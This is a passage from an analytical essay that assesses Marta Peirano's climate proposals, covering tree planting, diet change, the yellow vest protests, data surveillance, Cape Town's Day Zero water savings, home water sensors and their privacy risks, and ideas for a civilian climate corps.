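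Even a healthy plantation can serve as an excuse to keep emitting carbon. *Plantaciones de árboles para el mercado de carbono* (2024), published by WRM, which campaigns against such plantations, argues that selling carbon credits lets companies continue to burn fossil fuels. Miguel Ángel Soto, Greenpeace's forest campaigner in Spain, was less critical in Al Navío's *Cambio climático*. He would not call planting bad, but he wanted to prioritise making existing forests more resistant to fire, pests and drought, and he asked whether there would be water for the new trees.

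Cost is still a strong argument for forests. Fuss and colleagues give a range of about $5 to $53 a tonne, a small fraction of the price of direct air capture. They estimate that new forests could sustainably remove up to an extra 2.2 billion tonnes a year, but estimates range from almost nothing to 8.9 billion, partly because researchers disagree about how much land is available.

### Eating less meat

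Peirano's own proposal, giving up meat, could achieve so much mainly because of the land it would free. She told Pallarés that it would have a monumental effect, and that the enormous amount of land freed could capture carbon more efficiently than any machine now in development.

The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek, who in 2018 combined data from about 38,700 farms. They calculated that if nobody ate animal products, farming would need 76% less land and the food system's annual emissions would fall by 49%, or 6.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Plants growing back on the freed land could take up another 8.1 billion tonnes a year for a century. That is nearly four times what new forests remove now and more than five million times what direct air capture removed in 2025.

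Those figures assume that the whole world gives up milk and eggs as well as meat. A 2023 study by Marta Kozicka and colleagues tested a less drastic change, in which plant-based products replace half of all pork, chicken, beef and milk by 2050. Emissions from farming and land use would then be 31% lower than in 2020, and restoring forest on the spare land could double the climate benefit.

Freed land would also avoid some of the failures of planting campaigns, because forest often returns to abandoned farmland without anyone planting it. Smith and colleagues count this returning forest as carbon removal, but it grows slowly, and a fire can release the carbon again. No change of diet would reduce the 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people will emit from fossil fuels this year. Plaza y Valdés' *La hamburguesa que devoró el mundo* (2025) rightly argues that giving up animal products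 is indispensable but not enough.

Peirano's health argument is weaker. She blamed heart disease on 50 years of "insane" meat consumption, but death rates from heart disease in rich countries have fallen steeply over those years, largely because fewer people smoke and doctors have better treatments. Large studies do link processed meat to heart disease, so eating less of it is still sensible.

Peirano's argument about meat conflicts with her attack on consumer guilt. Researchers know how much meat matters because they added up the footprint of each food, and her remark about people who would rather die than give up bacon is itself an attempt to shame them. In an interview with Ambienta (2024), the Spanish political scientist Cristina Monge objects more generally to blaming citizens for not being responsible enough, because they have very little room to act.

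The best reply is that a society can change its diet without blaming individuals. Emma Garnett and colleagues found in 2019 that doubling the share of vegetarian options in Cambridge college cafeterias from a quarter to a half raised vegetarian sales by 41% to 79%. Governments also shape diets through subsidies. Anniek Kortleve and colleagues calculated in 2024 that 82% of the European Union's farm subsidies supported animal products, including the crops that feed livestock. Turning pasture into forest requires public decisions too. When one person gives up beef, the landowner can sell that beef to somebody else unless a government pays for the land's restoration or requires it.

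On this view, a carbon footprint is useful for showing which changes matter, but it does harm when companies use it to decide who may complain. Clayton reaches a similar conclusion. She quotes the environmental scientist Sean Anderson, who hopes people will spend at least twice as long supporting climate policies as they spend on a carbon calculator.

### Helping people who cannot afford the change

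Peirano concludes from the yellow vest protests that collective change can still make the wrong people pay. In late 2018 protesters blocked roads across France over a planned rise in fuel taxes, including about 6.5 cents on a litre of diesel. The government had recently replaced its wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, which made it harder to ask for shared sacrifice. It cancelled the fuel tax rise in December.

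Peirano's remedy is to help those who cannot afford to switch, but money alone may not be enough. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people soon after the protests began and found that most rejected a carbon tax even if the state shared the revenue equally among all adults. Many who would have gained from the scheme expected to lose money. More visible help may work better. In January 2024 France offered electric cars to lower-income commuters from about €100 a month, and closed the scheme after six weeks because it had received 50,000 orders, twice the number planned.

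The same problem applies to meat. People can stop eating it without losing money, but livestock farmers would lose their living, and a tax on meat would take a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Denmark has tried to address the farmers' losses in advance. In 2024 its government agreed with farming and conservation groups to tax livestock emissions from 2030, return the early revenue to the industry to help it change, and pay for 250,000 hectares of new forest.

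## Surveillance, shared water data and neighbourhood action

Peirano wants people to face climate emergencies with their neighbours, and she thinks the digital systems they use every day make this harder. The essay's publisher says their makers designed them to manage people during the crisis, not the crisis itself. Peirano had gone further when she told Moreno (2019) that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* was a book about climate change. She said companies were building their surveillance systems in anticipation of climate change, which they regarded as an opportunity.

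### From data to control

Peirano argues that platforms make money by extracting data, so they need to keep people looking at the screen for as long as possible. She told Moreno that addiction is only a tool for this. Records of where people go, what they buy and whom they know help a company or government find individuals, predict what they will do, and influence or stop them. Peirano expects this power to matter more as the climate worsens. She predicts that great numbers of desperate people will move around the planet, and that companies that care little about nation states will watch both the crowds and the individuals in them. The same companies could also end up managing scarce resources such as water.

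Screens also take people's attention away from where they live. Peirano told Taube and Woznicki that people need to disconnect from those who love the same songs and books, and reconnect with their neighbours.

Peirano's main example of control is Palantir, the data analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded and the CIA's investment fund helped finance. She told Moreno that Donald Trump had taken citizenship away from people who had held it for twenty years, and that Thiel's help let him find them anywhere and put them in detention centres. US immigration officers did use Palantir software, which combined records from many agencies, to find people to arrest. But the first Trump administration filed only dozens of cases a year to strip naturalised Americans of citizenship, and nobody has shown that it was preparing for climate migration.

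She also warned that people who bought cheap Amazon cameras with facial recognition would be doing unpaid surveillance for the company. Amazon's Ring cameras had no facial recognition at the time, but the company added it in 2025. In the interview with Taube and Woznicki, her example of dangerous dependence was Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria killed about 3,000 people in 2017, many of them during months without electricity. The example doesn't fit her argument well, because a public company owned the island's grid and had neglected it for years, so public ownership alone was not enough to protect people.

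These cases support her fear that data can be used for control, but not her claim about why companies built the systems. Advertising paid for most of them, and Palantir began with counter-terrorism. The claim that these systems cannot help with the climate is also too strong. Google, whose business depends on personal data, publishes free river flood forecasts for dozens of countries. Peirano's other version of the argument, that the owners misuse tools that could help, fits the evidence better.

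In 2023 Peirano extended the argument to ChatGPT, which she described to Ramos as a more specialised form of platform capitalism. She said that earlier platforms kept people's communications, while ChatGPT keeps their most intimate thoughts, whether they pay for it or not. She expected people to deal with banks, doctors and work through AI models. She also feared that lonely people would talk to a voice that seems to understand them and no longer form the large groups that organise social movements. Peirano overstated how freely OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can use these conversations, because users can stop it from training on them. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, which strengthens her comparison with older platforms.

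### Cape Town and Day Zero

Cape Town is Peirano's main example of people managing a climate emergency together. She told Pallarés that she had looked for technically capable countries that were running out of water, and that Cape Town was the only city to have considered that its taps might run dry. It was not the only one, since the main reservoirs of Chennai, in India, dried up in 2019, but Cape Town's case is the best documented.

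Cape Town gets nearly all its water from dams that fill in winter. Three dry winters, from 2015 to 2017, caused a drought that researchers expect about once in 300 years. *Drought response impacts on household water use practices in Cape Town* (Matikinca, Ziervogel and Enqvist, 2020) describes how the city lowered its limit on water use from 100 litres per person per day in June 2017 to 87 in July and 50 in February 2018. In October 2017 the city adopted the name "Day Zero" for the day when the dams would fall to 13.5% of capacity. Officials would then shut off most household taps, and people would queue at some 200 collection points for 25 litres each a day. In January 2018 officials expected Day Zero in April. Over the next few weeks they moved the date to May, June and then July, and on 7 March they cancelled it for the year.

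*How different Cape Town residential suburbs helped*, a study of municipal billing records, reports that the city's water use fell from a summer peak of 1.2 billion litres a day to less than 500 million. Booysen, Visser and Burger (2018) report in *Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town's "Day Zero"* that average household use fell from 540 litres a day in January 2015 to 280 in January 2018.

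These savings were probably enough to prevent Day Zero, by a rough calculation. Using 700 million fewer litres a day for four months saves about 84 billion litres, or 9% of the dams' capacity. The dams were about 21% full in mid-May 2018, so at the old peak rate of use they would probably have fallen below 13.5%.

New machinery contributed much less, which supports Peirano's argument. The city spent most of its drought budget of 1.4 billion rand ($86 million) on three emergency desalination plants, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Day Zero still looms over Cape Town* (2022). The plants supplied no water until May 2018, after the city had cancelled Day Zero. Together they could produce about 16 million litres a day, around 3% of demand, even after demand had fallen.

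But her account leaves out the role of farms and rain. The city credited the first long postponement of Day Zero, from April to May, to farms using less water. The farms had little choice, because the national government had cut their allocation by about 60%. Winter rain then filled the dams to nearly 70% by September. Saving water had delayed Day Zero, but a fourth dry winter could have brought the threat back.

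### Why people used less

Peirano credits the city with making people aware that they had to manage water intelligently and collectively. Gentle appeals had little effect at first. Booysen and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages encouraging people to save water cut household use by only 0.6% to 1.3% in 2015 and 2016. Warning letters to the heaviest users in March 2017 cut use by 3%.

Their own results suggest that fear worked better. They had minute-by-minute readings from 16 homes and tested whether daily use changed suddenly, or its trend changed, after particular dates. They found no significant change when the city introduced stricter limits in September 2017 and February 2018. But on 4 October 2017 the city published a disaster plan that mentioned sending in soldiers and police once the taps were off. A week later, as alarm spread through the press and social media, use in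 these homes dropped by about 100 litres a day and then kept falling. The fall stopped two weeks later, when the provincial premier and the national water minister reassured people.

The sample was only sixteen homes, most of them belonging to affluent people who had chosen to have a meter, but their water use broadly followed the same trend as the median for more than 400,000 households in the city. The episode also gives some support to Peirano's call for scientists and citizens to work together. On 11 October, the date of the sharp drop, a group of scientists publicly said the city's plan to pump groundwater was impossible. Nobody can separate the effect of their warning from that of the general panic, though, and a city cannot rely on panic to reduce water use every summer.

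Confusing rules made things worse. In September 2017 the city kept the limit of 87 litres per person per day but capped each property at 20,000 litres a month, almost twice what a family of four could use within that limit. Water use in the metered homes rose from about 250 litres a day to over 350 in the following weeks. The city may have meant the higher cap for crowded properties, but it did not explain this clearly.

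Researchers disagree about the effect of higher prices. Matikinca and colleagues interviewed 20 people who paid their own water bills and who considered tariffs ineffective and the Day Zero campaign more persuasive. A brief from the researchers' university institute, the African Climate and Development Initiative, adds that most respondents worried that rich households could pay and carry on as before. Yet *How different Cape Town residential suburbs helped* concludes that restrictions and tariffs together changed how everyone used water. People may not recognise how much a price affects them. Billing records cannot easily show whether tariffs or restrictions mattered more, because the city raised tariffs and tightened restrictions at the same time.

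Peirano was right that the savings lasted. At the end of 2021 the city was using 700 to 800 million litres a day, at most two-thirds of its old summer peak. Kevin Winter, a geographer at the University of Cape Town, told the reporters that the memory of Day Zero was the reason.

### Who carried the burden

The savings look less like a shared effort when broken down by income. Middle-income and richer suburbs cut their water use by 59% and 58%, while poorer ones cut theirs by 32%. Rich households could stop filling pools and watering gardens, but many poor ones had little use left to cut. According to a news column headed *NEWS*, some township residents pointed out that they already lived on 25 litres a day or less, the level to which Day Zero would have reduced the rest of the city.

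The city also fitted some homes with devices that restrict the flow of water. In August 2017 it threatened to install them at heavy users' expense, but it had been putting them in poor households since 2007, often in return for cancelling debts. In *The Critique of Everyday Drought*, Karunananthan (2024) draws on 43 interviews with women who organise for water justice in the city's townships and informal settlements. She argues that policies meant to prepare Cape Town for climate change have deepened the divisions left by apartheid. Because she interviewed activists, the interviews cannot show how common each complaint is, but they cover people whom the billing study had to leave out because no meter recorded their use properly.

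Poorer residents have also produced the closest thing in Cape Town to Peirano's neighbourhood action. Activists from the Western Cape Water Caucus went door to door asking people for a story about water and entered the answers in a phone-based tool. University of Cape Town's *Metropoles must engage with communities to understand water issues* (2022) describes the 300 stories they collected, about leaking taps, sewage and confusing bills that kept coming even though a device restricted the supply. The city said it wanted to support this kind of data. Residents could describe these problems in their own words, while an automatic meter records only the flow of water.

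### A sensor in every home

Peirano told Pallarés that every home should have a smart water sensor. It would show people how much they use, and she imagined them checking it as eagerly as cryptocurrency investors check prices. Residents who pooled their readings would also learn the state of their building's pipes and whether leaks were adding to their bills. She saw this as a way to live in a community that shares services rather than a society that only buys them.

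The meters that Booysen and colleagues used recorded the flow every minute, to the nearest half litre. In a house without leaks, the flow stops for long periods at night, so a flow that never stops usually means a leak. A toilet that loses half a litre a minute wastes 720 litres a day, more than an average Cape Town household used before the drought. In a block of flats, one flat's meter can't show water lost from the shared pipes, but residents can add up their readings and subtract the total from the reading on the building's main meter. If 20 flats use 8,000 litres in a day and the main meter shows 9,500, the shared pipes or taps account for the other 1,500.

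Trials show that feedback can help people use less water, though the savings don't always last. Martine Visser and colleagues reported in 2021 that Cape Town schools cut their water use by 15% to 26% when they received feedback from smart meters. In Valencia, Spain, nearly half the households in one programme kept up meaningful savings for more than two years, according to *After Day Zero*, in which the consultancy DNA Economics describes work by Andrea Cominola and colleagues. But Kelly Fielding and colleagues found in an Australian trial, published in 2013, that savings disappeared after about a year. Savings from finding and fixing leaks may last longer than savings from changed habits, because a repaired pipe keeps saving water even if people stop checking their usage.

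### Keeping the sensor from becoming a spy

A water sensor collects the kind of intimate data that Peirano warns about. Stellenbosch University's *When usage matters* reports, from hourly readings in Cape Town, that households first cut their water use in the early mornings and evenings, and later in the middle of weekday mornings, when residents were out and their domestic workers were using the water. A burglar could use such readings to learn when a house is empty, and an employer could use them to check on a cleaner.

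Much therefore depends on who holds the data. Peirano told Taube and Woznicki that people cannot rely on infrastructure whose workings and goals they don't know. She called the GPL her religion, referring to a licence that keeps software free for anyone to inspect and change. Open software would let residents check what a sensor records, but it would not stop a water company from selling the readings. A safer design would keep the detailed readings inside the home and share only a daily total, which is enough to find a leak in the shared pipes.

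Neighbours can be intrusive too. During the drought, Cape Town published a colour-coded map of household water use that showed people who on their street was saving water. The map may have encouraged some people, but it also made it easier for neighbours to shame one another, and Peirano objects when oil companies shame consumers.

Devices that can cut off the supply are a separate danger, but an easier one to avoid, because a sensor can measure water without having a valve. *Climate change adaptation and local government* points out in its discussion of Day Zero that South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water. Yet in 2009 the country's Constitutional Court allowed Johannesburg to use prepayment meters in Soweto that stopped the water when a household had used its free allowance and had no credit. A community that wants sensors only for information should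 therefore insist on devices that cannot shut off the water.

Peirano also wants a sensor in every home, which raises the question of whether households could refuse one. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a law that would have made smart gas and electricity meters compulsory, largely because of privacy concerns, and the government later let households refuse them. A similar right would make water data less complete, but residents could still find a building's leaks if those who refused a sensor read their ordinary meters once a week and added the figures to the total.

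### The civil army

Peirano proposes a "civil army against climate change" for work that sensors cannot do, such as repairing pipes. She told Pallarés that the idea came from the American philosopher William James and that she wanted to bring military discipline, comradeship and values into civic life.

James was a pacifist, but in "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910) he argued that the peace movement would fail unless it offered a substitute for what people admire in war, namely courage, discipline and a willingness to put the group before oneself. He therefore proposed conscripting all young men for several years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would work in mines, on fishing boats and on roads, and wash dishes. James thought it unjust that some people had nothing but toil while others never had to do any, and he hoped that rich young men would come back with more sympathy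 for the people whose labour supported them.

That concern for equality suits Peirano's politics, but James also saw nature as an enemy for people to conquer, an attitude close to the one she traces back to Genesis in her opening chapter. A climate army would instead have to protect forests and rivers from people. It would also have to decide whether to use conscription, which James wanted and Peirano did not mention to Pallarés.

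The Civilian Conservation Corps, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933, shows what such an army can do. Over nine years, about three million unemployed young men lived in camps run largely by the US Army. They planted some three billion trees, fought fires, and built trails and shelters in hundreds of parks. They earned $30 a month and sent most of it home. Anna Aizer and colleagues, who traced former members through official records, reported in 2024 that those who served longer lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes, though they were no more likely to find work soon after leaving.

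The corps also had serious faults. It excluded women and segregated most of its camps by race. Its crews planted kudzu, an Asian vine, to hold the soil in the South, but it smothered native vegetation. Peirano makes a similar complaint about the trees politicians plant. Despite the corps's popularity, Congress stopped funding it in 1942, when the war had given young men other work. A climate army that depended on a yearly budget could disappear just as quickly.

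### The limits of local action

Even a permanent corps would leave most industrial emissions untouched. More than half of cement's emissions, for example, come from the limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide in the kiln, so a cement works would still pollute if it ran entirely on clean energy. Neighbours can mend pipes, insulate houses and share solar panels, but they cannot change how cement is made. Robinson's objection that local efforts leave the system unchanged applies here. Cape Town is not a counterexample, because its residents adapted to a drought without reducing the emissions that make such droughts more likely.

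Peirano's best reply is that neighbours are only part of her plan, which also relies on scientists and brave political leaders. A Dutch lawsuit shows how citizens and scientists can pressure a government. The environmental foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change, citing the findings of the United Nations' climate panel. In December 2019 the country's Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam early, and the country narrowly met the target, with help from the pandemic and a mild winter.

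The citizens in that case used the courts to tackle a source of pollution that the residents of a single street could not have dealt with alone. They did so without waiting for the brave politicians Peirano asks for. The government fought the case through three courts and acted under a judge's order.
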